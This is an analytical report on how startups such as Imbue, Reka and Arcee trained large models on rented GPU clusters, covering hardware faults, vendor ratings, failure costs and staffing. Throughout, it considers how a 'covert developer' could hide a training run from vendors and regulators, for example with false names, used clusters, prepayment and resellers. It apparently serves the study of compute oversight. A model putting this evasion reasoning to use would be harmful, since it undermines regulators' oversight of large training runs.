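Before managed clusters were common, most startups that wanted to train a large model rented GPUs and handled everything else themselves. Two American startups, Imbue and Reka, described this work in unusual detail. Imbue set up one cluster of about 4,000 GPUs, starting with servers that had no operating system. Reka rented as many as six clusters from several vendors and could compare them.

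### The people behind Imbue's cluster

Imbue's *From bare metal to a 70B model*, first published in June 2024, describes the cluster of 4,088 H100s in 511 servers on which the company trained a 70-billion-parameter model. The cluster was part of a larger order. Dell's *Imbue to Develop Next-Generation AI Models* (2023) announced a $150 million agreement for nearly 10,000 H100s, which the cloud company Voltage Park would manage. A nonprofit founded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Jed McCaleb owned Voltage Park, which launched in 2023 offering large customers only bare metal, with support for Slurm and Kubernetes to follow. It is unclear who owned Imbue's machines, because Imbue writes of "our own infrastructure" while Voltage Park named Imbue as a customer of its cloud.

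Imbue's infrastructure team had three to six people, depending on the week, its technology chief, Josh Albrecht, said in *State of the Art*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview. Staff at Dell, NVIDIA and the data-centre company H5 did much of the physical work, including plugging in both ends of 12,000 cables. Imbue also thanks five Voltage Park employees by name for their support. Imbue in turn advised Voltage Park on which parts to order and how to design its clusters' networks.

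### From bare metal to a working cluster

Each server had a small separate processor that let engineers control the machine remotely, even with no operating system installed. Imbue's team used this processor to install Linux on one server by hand, then installed it on the others from that server over the network. About 10% of the machines failed to boot. Most had physical faults, such as miswired cables, broken power supplies, bad drives or GPUs that the system did not detect. The engineers wrote automatic checks for these faults, sent some machines back to Dell and asked the data centre to repair others. They used the healthy machines in the meantime.

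Many of the servers that booted could not handle real GPU work. Technicians had to slide 200-pound servers out of their racks, take out the GPUs and put them back in. In about a quarter of the servers, they also had to reseat internal cables, which came loose easily during other repairs.

The network caused even more trouble. Imbue used InfiniBand, a type of fast network common in AI clusters, with 320 switches in three layers. Albrecht told Latent Space that a standard cluster at the time had about 1,000 GPUs and two layers, so this one already needed a partly custom design. The management software could not find the switches at all. Imbue traced this to a mistake in the top layer of the wiring plan, which had produced eight separate networks instead of one. After the rewiring, almost every port reported high temperatures, some above 70 °C, before any data had passed through. Gaps between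 the switches let hot air flow back to the front of the racks.

Other faults appeared only under load, when connections repeatedly failed and recovered. InfiniBand can route data around a bad link, but rerouting became unreliable once about 10% of the network had problems. To find the weak links, the engineers wrote a program that pushed as much data as possible through every port at once. Most ports ran at more than 97% of their theoretical capacity, and some switches crashed. The team kept the ports that survived and disabled the others or sent them for repair.

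During these repairs, Imbue trained smaller models on 100 to 200 servers, often picking machines at random and keeping the ones that worked. The engineers learned that a few bad machines caused most of the failures and kept breaking in new ways until someone properly fixed them. They built a list of reliable servers and kept 10–20% more of them than each run needed. Imbue's account gives a rule of thumb that 3% of machines break every week, which would be about 15 of its 511 servers. Albrecht later said that the figure came from other companies and that Imbue's own rate was quite a bit lower.

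The training run was probably short by comparison. According to Latent Space, Imbue used about a seventh as much data as Meta did for Llama 3 70B, which would be roughly 2 trillion tokens. Training on that much data would take about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over a quarter of Beam's pretraining compute. At 40% MFU, the full cluster could have finished in about a week, whereas Imbue was still improving its health checks months after it began using the machines.

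### Finding the machine that slows down the rest

A health check is a short program that tests whether a server is fit for training. Imbue's checks counted the GPUs, looked for memory errors and full disks, and compared driver versions. One check read each server's system log and flagged any line the engineers had not seen before. Together, the checks gave a yes or no for each server. Longer network tests took about 15 minutes. A test for random stalls across several servers could take 12 to 24 hours, so the team ran it mainly on new machines.

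When a run stalled, Imbue's engineers could rarely tell from the error message which machine was at fault, because all GPUs waited ten minutes for an exchange of data to finish and then reported the same timeout. The engineers modified NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs, to record which exchanges were in progress, so they could look for the server whose messages were missing.

Slow runs gave even less information, but the engineers found that the shape of the MFU curve often pointed to the cause:

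| MFU compared with the expected level | Usual cause at Imbue |
|---|---|
| Below 10% from the start | Dead network switch, or a bad connection between a GPU and its network card |
| About 30% from the start | One server where GPUs could not send data directly to the network card |
| 60–80% from the start | Faulty network link, or a slowed-down CPU |
| Sharp drops at regular intervals | Checkpoints or evaluations, so no fault |
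| Slow decline that a restart cures | Python's automatic memory clean-up |
| Good at first, then drops to 70% every 15 seconds | Overheating or a weak power supply |

The memory clean-up, an otherwise harmless routine, slowed down the synchronous run because each of the hundreds of processes paused for it at a different moment, and every pause held up all the others. The engineers turned off the automatic clean-up and scheduled it for the same moment on every server.

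If the checks found nothing, the team searched by elimination. For example, if a job on 48 servers keeps failing, the engineers run a small job on each of six groups of eight servers, then regroup the servers and run one on each of eight groups of six. Usually one job fails in each round, and the server that took part in both failed jobs is faulty. This takes 14 small jobs instead of 48 separate tests, and it catches faults that appear only when servers work together.

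Imbue automated as much as it could because it did not have enough people for constant repairs. After a crash, its software ran health checks on every available server and restarted the job from the last checkpoint on the healthiest ones. Other scripts read the network's event log, disabled bad links and requested repairs. Neoclouds now sell much the same service. The engineers also kept copies of their data inside the cluster, because its shared internet connection carried only about 10 gigabits a second. Sending the 140-gigabyte, 70-billion-parameter model to all 511 servers over that connection would have taken about 16 hours.

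Imbue published most of its health checks and its modified version of NCCL. It left out a check that applied only to Dell machines and another that Dell had written. Albrecht warned that much of the remaining tooling was specific to this cluster, but he expected most of the lessons to carry over and a second cluster to take much less time. The written account is probably more useful to a newcomer than the scripts, because it links symptoms to causes that Imbue's engineers had to discover for themselves.

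### Reka and its vendors

Reka trained its models on rented clusters, and its co-founder Yi Tay described their problems in *Training great LLMs entirely from ground up in the wilderness as a startup* (2024). Some clusters had only annoying faults that a few hours of programming could fix, while others failed every few hours and were unusable. Even clusters from the same vendor could differ greatly, and Reka could rarely tell in advance what it would get.

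*Reka Core, Flash, and Edge* (Ormazabal, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives estimated server failures at four unnamed vendors. The early phase is the first few weeks after the vendor hands over a cluster. The last column converts the later figures to a common size.

| Vendor | GPUs | Failures per week, early phase | Failures per week, later | Later, per 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | more than 20 | 3 | 1.5 |
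| B | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 300 | not given | 3 | 10 |
| C | 100 | more than 30 | 3 | 30 |
| D | 300 | not given | 2 | 6.7 |

With the same number of GPUs, vendor C's servers failed 15 times as often as vendor B's. In its early phase, vendor C's cluster of 100 GPUs failed about every five and a half hours. Meta's Llama 3 run had about three unexpected interruptions a week per 1,000 GPUs, and Reka's better vendors did well even by that standard. Ormazabal and colleagues found that a cluster's stability depended heavily on whether earlier customers had used it for distributed training. Those customers had, in effect, done the testing that Imbue did itself. A covert developer would therefore do well to rent used machines, although adding new servers to a cluster could make it unstable again for days or weeks.

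Slow storage could disrupt training even when the servers were stable. On some clusters, saving a checkpoint took so long that it timed out, and MFU collapsed whenever a colleague copied a large amount of data. In *The 10,000x Yolo Researcher Metagame*, a 2024 Latent Space interview, Tay recalled that saving a 20-billion-parameter model on a slow file system could take around 30 minutes. By the Young/Daly rule, a cluster with both that delay and vendor C's early failure rate should save about every 2.4 hours, and it would still lose roughly 40% of its time to saving and repeated work. Reka's engineers installed Ceph, a file system that was much faster but took effort to maintain. They also wrote tools for monitoring and faster checkpoints.

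The vendors' support was just as uneven. Tay describes some staff as polite, while others sent canned replies or blamed the customer for everything. One or more vendors accidentally deleted Reka's checkpoints. Deliveries were also late, sometimes by months. Tay left Google in spring 2023, but more than 90% of Reka's computing power came online only in mid-December. Until then the company worked mainly with about 500 A100s, the previous generation of chip. It eventually had about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s.

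Reka bore almost all the cost of failures. When a bad server stopped a job, vendors normally refunded only that server. In a job on 500 GPUs, for example, a four-hour outage wastes 2,000 GPU-hours, and a refund for one eight-GPU server covers 32 of them. Tay told Latent Space that none of the vendors he knew would share the rest of the loss, and most could not swap in a spare server while a job was running. Reka's engineers took turns watching the runs and sometimes got up at night to restart them. Tay said this was unhealthy to keep up for long.

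### A few people, but not just any people

Reka had about 20 employees, three to five of whom worked on pretraining. Its 21-billion-parameter model, Flash, needed only several hundred H100s for several weeks. Its largest model, Core, followed two months later. So a covert developer would not need a large infrastructure team for a run of this size, even on bare metal rented from unreliable vendors.

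It would need very good people, though. Tay had helped lead work on Google's PaLM 2 model, and some of his colleagues at Reka had worked with him there. Others came straight from their doctorates. Experience with the hardware mattered less. Tay had trained models only on Google's own chips and found NVIDIA's software completely unfamiliar, but he and his team learned what they needed within a year. Albrecht also attributed Imbue's results to a few people who were "very, very good at what they do". Free software saved both teams some work. Imbue borrowed code from Megatron and DeepSpeed, while Reka built on PyTorch. Tay was surprised that with some packages he had to write a converter to change how a model was split. Megatron now does this conversion itself.

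Using a cloud provider did not remove the need for such people either. Databricks, a software company, trained models on six or seven clouds and left the hardware to them because there was too much to handle. Its chief AI scientist, Jonathan Frankle, who joined Albrecht's interview with Latent Space, still ended up discussing firmware, batches of network cables and even power contracts with the providers. Albrecht preferred to call Dell or NVIDIA directly about faults, since going through a cloud provider would only have added a step. Databricks later sold what it had learned as part of its own training service.

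For a covert developer, the vendor's staff are the bigger worry. Even with bare metal, they can learn much more than the size and length of the rental. People from at least four companies helped to get Imbue's cluster working, and they knew that it joined 4,000 GPUs in one network at full speed, which hardly anyone needs except to train a large model. Somebody also had to authorise every repair and explain what the machines were supposed to do. A covert developer's cover story would have to convince engineers who know what such clusters are for.

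Reka rented from several vendors because GPUs were scarce. Renting this way would let each vendor see only part of the project, but the main training run normally has to stay on one fast network, so the vendor of the largest cluster would still see that run.

Both companies were describing their own successes, and teams that failed had less reason to publish. Their accounts show that a small team could do the work, but not how often one would succeed. Outsiders could test Reka's models, and its Core model entered a public ranking of chatbots in seventh place. Imbue never released its 70-billion-parameter model, so nobody else could check its claim to have beaten GPT-4o on reasoning tasks.

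### What became of them

Imbue has moved from training its own models to building software for people who program with AI. In October 2025 it released Sculptor, a tool for running several coding agents in parallel. According to an Imbue essay by Albrecht, the company's leaders decided at the start of 2026 that it had lost its way, and reorganised it into small teams that each publish their own open software.

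Reka kept developing models and raised $110 million in 2025. In June 2026 it merged with the AI company Moonvalley to work on models and infrastructure for robots and other physical systems, according to AAP's *Reka and Moonvalley Join Forces to Advance Models and Infrastructure*. Tay had already returned to Google DeepMind after a year and a half at Reka.

Voltage Park also changed, and now runs Slurm for its customers and offers managed Kubernetes. Nanos, Nishball and Patel call its history a story of "turnaround and redemption" in *ClusterMAX 2.0*, their comparison of GPU clouds, although they needed several attempts to start a test cluster on Voltage Park.

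## CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe: clusters run by the vendor

Imbue's engineers spent months installing operating systems, tracing bad cables and writing health checks. On a managed cluster, the vendor does that work. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Nebius and Crusoe sell these clusters, and so do the hyperscalers (the giant general-purpose cloud companies). Amazon's is SageMaker HyperPod.

Most of the independent evidence on these services comes from ClusterMAX, a rating of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis runs the same jobs on small clusters at dozens of vendors and interviews the vendors' customers.

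### From the order to the first job

A new server first goes through burn-in, a period of heavy load that makes weak parts fail before a customer depends on them. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Nebius* that the company tests its servers at the factory, after installation, under its virtualisation software, and finally as a complete cluster. CoreWeave also runs long jobs across many servers at once. In *CoreWeave*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel note that other vendors tend to stress single servers and test the network separately. That approach can miss faults that appear only when the GPUs and their connections heat up and expand together.

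Burn-in takes longer on NVIDIA's newer racks, which join 72 GPUs through a shared set of copper connections called the backplane. After replacing a backplane, technicians check that every connector lines up, load matching firmware on all the parts, and start the rack's switches before its servers. Then they tune the electrical signals on each link, install the operating system, connect the rack to the wider network and repeat the burn-in. A bad link can force them to start over. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure takes from nine hours to several days.

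The next job is running the scheduler. Researchers like Slurm because they can submit a script and let it wait in a queue until enough GPUs are free. Kubernetes is better at keeping software running as machines join and leave the cluster. Many vendors therefore run Slurm on top of Kubernetes, and some do it much better than others.

CoreWeave's version, SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes), dates from 2023. Slurm schedules every job, including those submitted through Kubernetes, so one queue covers the whole cluster. A lab can run small experiments on idle servers, and the main training run takes over one of those servers when one of its own fails. CoreWeave's *Why SUNK Redefines the AI Research Cluster for Production-Grade Training* also lists automatic user accounts, placement of jobs on closely connected servers, and detection of slow GPUs.

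Nebius wrote Soperator and publishes it as free software. *Introducing Managed Soperator* describes Nebius's self-service version, which at its launch in 2025 could create clusters of up to 32 GPUs in minutes. Customers had to contact Nebius for larger clusters, and its engineers needed a couple of days to set up one with a thousand GPUs. SemiAnalysis's testers found that drivers, connections between servers and training speed were in order from the start. The neoclouds Voltage Park and Gcore also use Soperator. A covert developer could install it on bare metal, but the free version lacked health checks and repaired itself only on Nebius's cloud.

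Crusoe's Slurm service was much less finished in late 2025. The login machine lacked a text editor, Python and Git (the standard tool for fetching code), and users didn't have permission to install them, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *Crusoe*. Five vendors had made the same mistake with Slinky, a free package from the makers of Slurm. Crusoe now advertises a managed Slurm that queues jobs back to back and places them on nearby servers.

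Amazon's HyperPod gave the testers the most trouble. In *Amazon Web Services (AWS)*, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe spending 14 straight hours setting up four servers, with calls from five Amazon engineers. The first attempt had too few control machines. The second failed when one server couldn't connect to the shared storage, and the third failed when Amazon ran out of the machine type the controller needed. The fourth worked because the testers added one server at a time. Amazon's engineers had known about the storage fault for over a year, and three other customers had run into the same problems.

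### Finding and replacing a bad machine

Once jobs are running, the vendor looks for faults with passive and active checks. Passive checks read error counters, temperatures and system logs without disturbing the job. They can catch a GPU that has stopped responding or a network link that keeps dropping out. Active checks run test programs on idle machines. SemiAnalysis expects vendors to run light tests every hour or day and more demanding ones every week. CoreWeave reads temperature sensors that NVIDIA's standard monitoring misses and compares errors across the cluster. If several servers on one switch port report errors, it suspects the switch, and if an error follows a server to a new position, it suspects the server or its cables.

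When a check fails, the scheduler "drains" the server, which means it stops sending jobs there, and the vendor brings in a replacement. A hot spare is already running and can join within minutes. With a cold spare, the customer waits for a repair that may take hours or days. *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) reports that vendors with experience of clusters above 4,000 GPUs keep 2–6% of their servers as hot spares. One fault usually takes out eight GPUs, but a faulty part in one of the new racks can take out all 72 of its GPUs.

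Crusoe's system finds and replaces a failed server in under five minutes, according to the company post *AutoClusters* (Mandava, 2026). SemiAnalysis simulated hardware faults on four servers in Amazon's HyperPod. Amazon's deep checks found the faults in under two minutes, and healthy servers took over in under 20 minutes. A similar test at the neocloud Ori triggered no alert and no replacement in 18 hours.

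After the replacement, the job normally restarts from its last checkpoint. Loading everything again takes 10 to 15 minutes on many clusters, while CoreWeave advertises about 90 seconds. Some newer software avoids the full restart:

- TorchFT, free software from PyTorch, lets the healthy groups of GPUs continue while the broken group recovers. It made training more than 10% slower in SemiAnalysis's first tests.
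- HyperPod's "checkpointless" training keeps extra copies of the model's state on other GPUs. Recovery takes under two minutes, but the copies use up GPU memory, and the software works only on Amazon's cloud.
- TorchPass, a licensed product from the company Clockwork, moves the work of a failing server to an idle one. It costs no speed, but some GPUs have to stand idle.

Meta had to write this kind of software for its 100,000-GPU cluster. A covert developer can now get it ready-made, although each of the two faster products either involves another company or ties the run to Amazon.

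### How far the vendors differ

ClusterMAX 2.0, from November 2025, rated 84 vendors and drew on interviews with over 140 customers. It used ten criteria: security, lifecycle (from setting up a cluster to leaving it), orchestration (mainly the scheduler), storage, networking, reliability, monitoring, pricing, partnerships and availability. The testers trained a Llama model across several servers, measured the network and compared the results with the expected speeds. They sorted the vendors into Platinum, Gold, Silver, Bronze and a group they did not recommend. Only 37 of the 84 received Bronze or higher. Version 2.1, from April 2026, added a few vendors without retesting the others.

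Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026), in *ClusterMAX 3.0*, published the newest ratings in September. They cover 77 vendors and raise the number of customers interviewed to well over 200. Only 19 vendors earned a medal this time, because SemiAnalysis had raised its standards. Some well-known names moved a long way in ten months:

| Vendor | November 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Platinum | Platinum |
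| Nebius | Gold | Platinum |
| Oracle | Gold | Gold |
| Google Cloud | Silver | Gold |
| Microsoft Azure | Gold | Silver |
| Lambda | Silver | Silver |
| Crusoe | Gold | Bronze |
| Fluidstack | Gold | Unavailable for testing |

The earlier review had warned that Crusoe might drop because many of its best engineers were leaving. A customer on a three-year contract can therefore end up with much worse service than it chose.

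The ratings are seriously weak on long-term reliability, which matters most for a long training run. Each test lasted about five days, often on only two or four servers, and Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure reliability at scale over time. SemiAnalysis has to rely on customers' memories and vendors' own figures instead. It also sent vendors the criteria in advance, and some vendors installed Slurm for the first time about a week before handing over their cluster.

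Reported failure rates vary widely. A cluster of 2,048 GPUs would have about one failure a day at the rate Meta saw with Llama 3, and about two at the rate in an example Nebius published (13 failures in two weeks on 1,024 GPUs). Some customers of Gold and Silver vendors told SemiAnalysis that they had five or more failures a day for long periods on clusters of one to two thousand GPUs. Nebius has also advertised a 3,000-GPU cluster that ran for 56.6 hours without a failure, which SemiAnalysis dismisses as cherry-picking.

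Customers still meet many of the faults that Imbue and Reka described. Early users of Crusoe's data centre in Iceland complained of unstable network links and file systems that disconnected at random. Crusoe had to clean the ends of 20,000 optical fibres because of dust, which some people blamed on a nearby volcano. On Amazon's network, data sent between GPUs passes through several layers of software before it reaches the hardware. If an exchange stalls, the error message may show only a timeout, and the customer can't test the lower layers itself. More than a dozen vendors had not fixed a flaw that let a program break out of its container, the software that isolates it from the rest of the machine, and take over the server.

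### What lost time costs

Nanos, Shan and Cheang's cost study adds the price of lost work to the rent. If the vendor has a hot spare, each failure costs:

GPU-hours lost = (time to notice + half the checkpoint interval + restart time) × GPUs in the job + replacement time × GPUs in the failed unit

The formula includes half the checkpoint interval because a failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints. With a cold spare, the whole job also waits for the replacement, so the replacement time moves inside the brackets.

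Their largest example is a pretraining run on 4,096 GPUs in a cluster of 5,184. The estimated loss is 6.14% with a Gold neocloud, 10.53% with a hyperscaler and 20.91% with a Silver neocloud. These figures come from a model, and much of the gap follows from its assumptions. In the model, the Gold customer uses TorchPass and the Silver customer restarts from checkpoints, although that choice depends partly on the customer. Almost half the hyperscaler's loss comes from an assumed 5% slowdown caused by checkpointless training. Crusoe, one of the three vendors behind the "Gold" average, has since dropped to Bronze.

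Small jobs hardly suffer. In the study's second example, a research cluster of 2,048 GPUs runs jobs of 64 GPUs each, and the loss is between 0.23% and 0.96%. The assumptions are 25,000 GPU-hours between failures at a Gold vendor and 15,000 at a Silver one. Gold staff notice a fault in 15 minutes and Silver staff in an hour, a Silver repair takes another hour, and the customer saves a checkpoint every hour. Applying the same assumptions to one job on all 2,048 GPUs, the case that matters for a covert developer, gives very different results:

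| Arrangement | Time between failures | Time lost per failure | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold vendor, hot spares | 12.2 hours | 55 minutes | 7.5% |
| Silver vendor, cold spares | 7.3 hours | 2 hours 45 minutes | 38% |
| Silver vendor, customer keeps its own spares | 7.3 hours | 1 hour 45 minutes | 24% |
| The same, but the customer finds faults in 15 minutes and saves every 15 | 7.3 hours | 38 minutes | 8.5% |

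The last row leaves out the rent for the spare servers, which would be under 2% for four. So a customer with a good engineer can make a mediocre cluster almost as productive as a good one by using health checks like those Imbue published. Without such an engineer, the customer has to pay for a better vendor or accept a much longer run.

We can compare these costs in units of five percentage points of goodput. Over a 30-day month, 2,048 GPUs provide 1,474,560 GPU-hours, so five points are 73,728 GPU-hours, or a day and a half of the whole cluster. The cost of those hours depends on the rental price, which has risen since the study's price data from August 2025. gmagazine gives $6.69 an hour as the lowest list price for a B200 among the large neoclouds in August 2026. Big customers normally pay less than the list price, so the cost today is probably between the figures in the last two rows.

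| Price per GPU-hour | Monthly rent for 2,048 GPUs | Cost of five points |
|---|---|---|
| $2.40 (B200, large neocloud contract, August 2025) | $3.5 million | $177,000 |
| $4.00 (GB300, the price in the study's pretraining example) | $5.9 million | $295,000 |
| $6.69 (B200, list price, August 2026) | $9.9 million | $493,000 |

A run of fixed size loses slightly more than this, because it has to make up the missing work. If goodput falls from 95% to 90%, a 30-day run takes 31.7 days.

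At $4 an hour, five points cost more in a month than an engineer does in a year, at the study's assumed $200,000. But a better vendor can cost more than it saves. In late 2025 CoreWeave charged roughly 10–15% more per GPU-hour than its direct competitors. Compared with a cheaper cluster that has 85% goodput, a 10% premium pays for itself only if it raises goodput to 93.5% or saves on staff. When GPU prices are equal, a Gold vendor's total cost in the study is 5–15% lower than a Silver vendor's for large training workloads.

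Setting up and debugging the cluster also takes time. For the large pretraining run, the study assumes that a hyperscaler's customer pays for a month of tuning before real work begins. On 5,184 GPUs at $4 an hour, that month costs $14.9 million. This adds less than 3% to the rent over a three-year contract, but a covert developer might want the cluster only for the 66 days needed to train a model of Beam's size on 2,048 GPUs. A month of tuning would then increase both the rent and the time by almost half. The study also assumes that two engineers each spend one week a month on network problems, which is about half a full-time job. Most Gold vendors' networks reach the expected speed with little or no tuning.

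### The work that remains

Even with a good managed cluster, the customer still has to split the model across GPUs, manage its checkpoints and monitor the training loss. Nanos and colleagues warn that above a thousand GPUs, customers cannot rely on the vendor to handle every failure, and they have to design their training code around the cluster they use.

Nobody has published a count of staff before and after a move to a managed cluster. The nearest evidence is testimonials CoreWeave chose for its website. Brian Belgodere of IBM, which runs clusters of thousands of GPUs with SUNK, writes that its platform engineers spend "less time firefighting". Sam Kottler of Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, credits CoreWeave's health checks and repairs with saving "significant operational overhead". Both companies evidently still employ infrastructure engineers, and neither gives a number.

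SemiAnalysis writes its ratings for a founder who has millions to billions of dollars to spend on computing but has never managed a large group of servers. Such a founder is a realistic customer, which suggests that the better vendors take over much of the work. Imbue needed three to six infrastructure people, but two or three would probably be enough for a similar run with a Platinum vendor, if researchers took turns watching the loss. HyperPod would reduce the team by less, since SemiAnalysis advises its customers to plan for "significant engineering effort". Cirrascale, a neocloud that provides bare metal and leaves all the software to the customer, would reduce it even less. Customers told SemiAnalysis that they dislike this arrangement.

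### Buying thousands of GPUs

Small clusters are easy to rent. At Nebius, a customer can sign up on the website, enter billing details and start. Clusters of thousands of GPUs usually require a contract, and the buyer negotiates the type of chip, network, storage and delivery date with the vendor's staff. Buyers often try a small cluster first, which is generally free at Gold-rated neoclouds but not at hyperscalers. Contracts run from a month to three years or more, and longer ones usually bring a lower price. In late 2025 CoreWeave offered no on-demand rental and rarely accepted short terms.

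They also negotiate over downtime. For the 72-GPU racks, some vendors guarantee that each server will work 99% of the time and each rack 95%, counting a rack as working if at least 16 of its 18 servers do. Others guarantee only the servers or only the racks. A 95% guarantee allows 36 hours of downtime a month without compensation, the same five percentage points as in the example above. For longer outages, some vendors reduce the current bill, while others give credit towards a future one. Customers and vendors often sued each other over the previous generation of chips, and Nanos and colleagues hope for fewer lawsuits this time.

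At $4 per GPU-hour, 2,048 GPUs cost $72 million a year. Many neoclouds borrow money to buy their chips. Crusoe, for example, arranged a $750 million credit line with the investment company Brookfield. A vendor with such debts has good reason to check whether an unknown customer can pay for the full term, or to ask for a large deposit. Prepayment is already common in the biggest deals. gmagazine reports four deals, apparently by Nebius in the second quarter of 2026, that averaged more than $1 billion each and were 70% prepaid. A rich covert developer could also offer to prepay, which would reduce the vendor's concern about its credit, but the vendor would probably remember a new company that had no products and could pay $72 million in advance.

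The shortage of GPUs makes it harder for buyers to stay anonymous. In September 2026 Nanos and colleagues wrote that supply had "gone to zero" and that Nebius could sell to a class of new AI labs at the price it set. A vendor with more buyers than machines can choose its customers, and an unknown buyer may have to tell the vendor about itself to get a place in the queue.

The vendor can infer much of a cluster's purpose from the order alone, before the first job starts. One large, fast network points to training, as it did with Imbue's cluster, and the amount of storage suggests what kind of model the buyer has in mind. In its examples, SemiAnalysis assumes 2 terabytes of storage per GPU for pretraining a language model, 12 for research on images and video, and 1 for running finished models. Usage data will later confirm what the vendor inferred from the order.

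Through daily operation, the vendor can also learn the names of people on a project and details of their work, even if no law requires it to collect them. SUNK can copy user accounts from the customer's staff directory, so the vendor's system may contain a list of the people on the project. CoreWeave also owns Weights & Biases, a popular service in which researchers record the loss and other results of their runs. A covert developer could use false names and keep its records elsewhere, but it would find it harder to avoid the vendor's engineers, who answer questions directly and sometimes work on the customer's setup. SemiAnalysis found that at one Gold vendor, the vendor and customer typically share the files that define how the cluster works. CoreWeave's own staff need the customer's approval for privileged access, and that access is logged.

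Some smaller vendors resell machines that larger companies run. When SemiAnalysis looked up the IP addresses of smaller vendors' machines, many belonged to Oracle, CoreWeave or Amazon. The reseller knows who signed the contract, while the company that runs the machines sees the workload but may not know whose it is. A regulator would need records from both companies to link the customer to the workload.

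## Arcee's Trinity Large: a 30-person company trains a 400-billion-parameter model

CoreWeave's customers say a managed cluster saves them work, but they don't say how many more people they would need without it. A rough count is possible for Arcee's largest training run, because the published account names the participants and their employers. Arcee, a San Francisco company with a staff of about 30, pretrained Trinity Large in the winter of 2025–26. The model is a mixture-of-experts with about 400 billion parameters, and Arcee trained it on 2,048 rented B300s, then NVIDIA's newest chips. In its January 2026 announcement, *Trinity Large*, the company admits that "we had never pretrained anything remotely like this before".

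### From 64 GPUs to 2,048

Arcee began in 2023 by adapting other companies' open-weight models for business customers. Its technology chief, Lucas Atkins, told the newsletter Interconnects that it had 64 H100s, which was enough for that work. Then Meta stopped releasing strong open models, and many of Arcee's American customers did not want to use Chinese ones. In July 2025 Arcee released a small model of its own, with 4.5 billion parameters, and started planning one almost 90 times as large.

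Arcee first trained two smaller mixture-of-experts models on up to 512 H200s. Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters, took a little over 30 days, and Trinity Mini, with 26 billion, took about 45. Mini was mainly a rehearsal for the large run and used the same optimizer and training software.

Arcee's researchers spent about two months choosing the design, mostly from other people's papers. They picked Muon, an optimizer that makes models learn faster than Adam does, partly because the Chinese developer of Kimi had already trained a very large model with it. They left out other promising techniques because each added another thing that could fail. Atkins said it took Arcee "quite a while" to get the GPU cluster, and the company scheduled Nano and Mini around when it would be free.

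*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple way of splitting the model across GPUs. The cluster ran 16 copies of the model, each spread over 128 GPUs with fully sharded data parallel. Each server also split the experts across its eight GPUs. Pretraining needed no tensor or pipeline parallelism. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of one copy takes up 6.4 terabytes, or 50 gigabytes per GPU, and a B300 holds more than 250. On 80-gigabyte H100s, the same layout would have left little room for activations. GPUs with more memory therefore make it easier to train a large model without a specialist in splitting models.

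### Counting the people

Sirovatka and colleagues list 66 contributors from three companies:

| Company | Main work | People named |
|---|---|---|
| Arcee | Model design, training and post-training | 29 |
| Prime Intellect | Running the clusters, and part of the training work | 7 |
| DatologyAI | Choosing and generating the training data | 30 |

More than half of the people named did not work for Arcee. Press reports about a "30-person lab" leave them out because they are on vendors' payrolls, and most figures for the size of an AI company leave out vendor staff for the same reason.

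The list doesn't show how much time each person spent. The 29 people it names from Arcee are nearly the whole company, but Atkins told Interconnects that 13 people worked on the model every day. DatologyAI probably named people who also worked for other customers. A reasonable estimate is about 20 people on the model and its infrastructure, and perhaps 10 to 30 more on the data.

Even 66 is too low, because it excludes the staff of the data centre that housed the B300s, the NVIDIA engineers who wrote the firmware, and the Meta engineers behind TorchTitan, which Arcee modified. According to Nebius' *Prime Intellect*, Prime Intellect first experimented on GB200s from Nebius, another cloud company, and the pretraining then took place on B300 servers. The technical report does not say who owned the B300 servers.

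Prime Intellect rents out GPU clusters and also trains models. It skipped pretraining for its 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 by building on an existing Chinese model. On Trinity Large, its engineers seem to have done much more than keep the machines running. Matej Sirovatka and Sami Jaghouar, the first two names on the technical report, work at Prime Intellect. In the slides for his talk *Trinity Large & torchtitan* (2026), Sirovatka jokes about walking into a meeting to announce that a software upgrade had made training 10% slower, and about getting an alert from the monitoring service. At least one vendor engineer was evidently testing the training software and watching the run.

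Arcee therefore rented much of an infrastructure team along with the GPUs, which is more than the managed clusters that CoreWeave or Nebius sell. The technical report uses "we" for all the companies, so readers often can't tell whether Arcee or Prime Intellect solved a particular problem. If all seven people at Prime Intellect worked on the run full-time, Arcee would have needed about 50% more people to do everything itself.

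DatologyAI prepared the training data, a service that vendors of GPU clusters don't offer. It selected the text for all three Trinity models and generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data for the largest. About 6.5 trillion of those came from rewriting good web pages, for example as questions and answers, and 800 billion were computer code. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens, sampled from a collection of 20 trillion. Generating that much synthetic data takes a large computing operation of its own, and DatologyAI wrote software that spreads the work over different clusters and types of GPU.

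A covert developer could do without such a data vendor. Nathan Lambert, who interviewed Atkins for Interconnects and trains open models himself, pointed out that anyone can download a good open dataset, though he expected it to be somewhat worse. Using one would keep up to 30 outsiders from learning about the project. Replacing Prime Intellect would be harder, since the developer would have to find several engineers experienced with large clusters.

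Both vendors also benefited from the publicity. Atkins said a successful model was good for DatologyAI too, and Prime Intellect's technology chief praised Arcee in an NVIDIA customer story. A secret customer can't offer a vendor's engineers a paper with their names on it, so it would probably have to pay more for the same commitment.

### The experts that collapsed

The most serious problem was distributing tokens among the model's experts, which had little to do with the machines. A mixture-of-experts model trains well only if its router gives every expert a fair share of the tokens. Most layers of Trinity Large have 256 experts and use four of them for each token, an unusually small fraction, plus one expert that is always active.

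Atkins said the first ten days were very bad. Each attempt began well, but after roughly a trillion tokens some experts received more and more of the text, others stopped being useful, and the loss stopped falling. At the run's average speed, a trillion tokens takes about two days, so ten days was enough for several failed attempts. Ten days on 2,048 GPUs would cost about $2 million at $4 per GPU-hour.

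The team tracked the problem with a measure called MaxVio:

MaxVio = (tokens sent to the busiest expert − average per expert) ÷ average per expert

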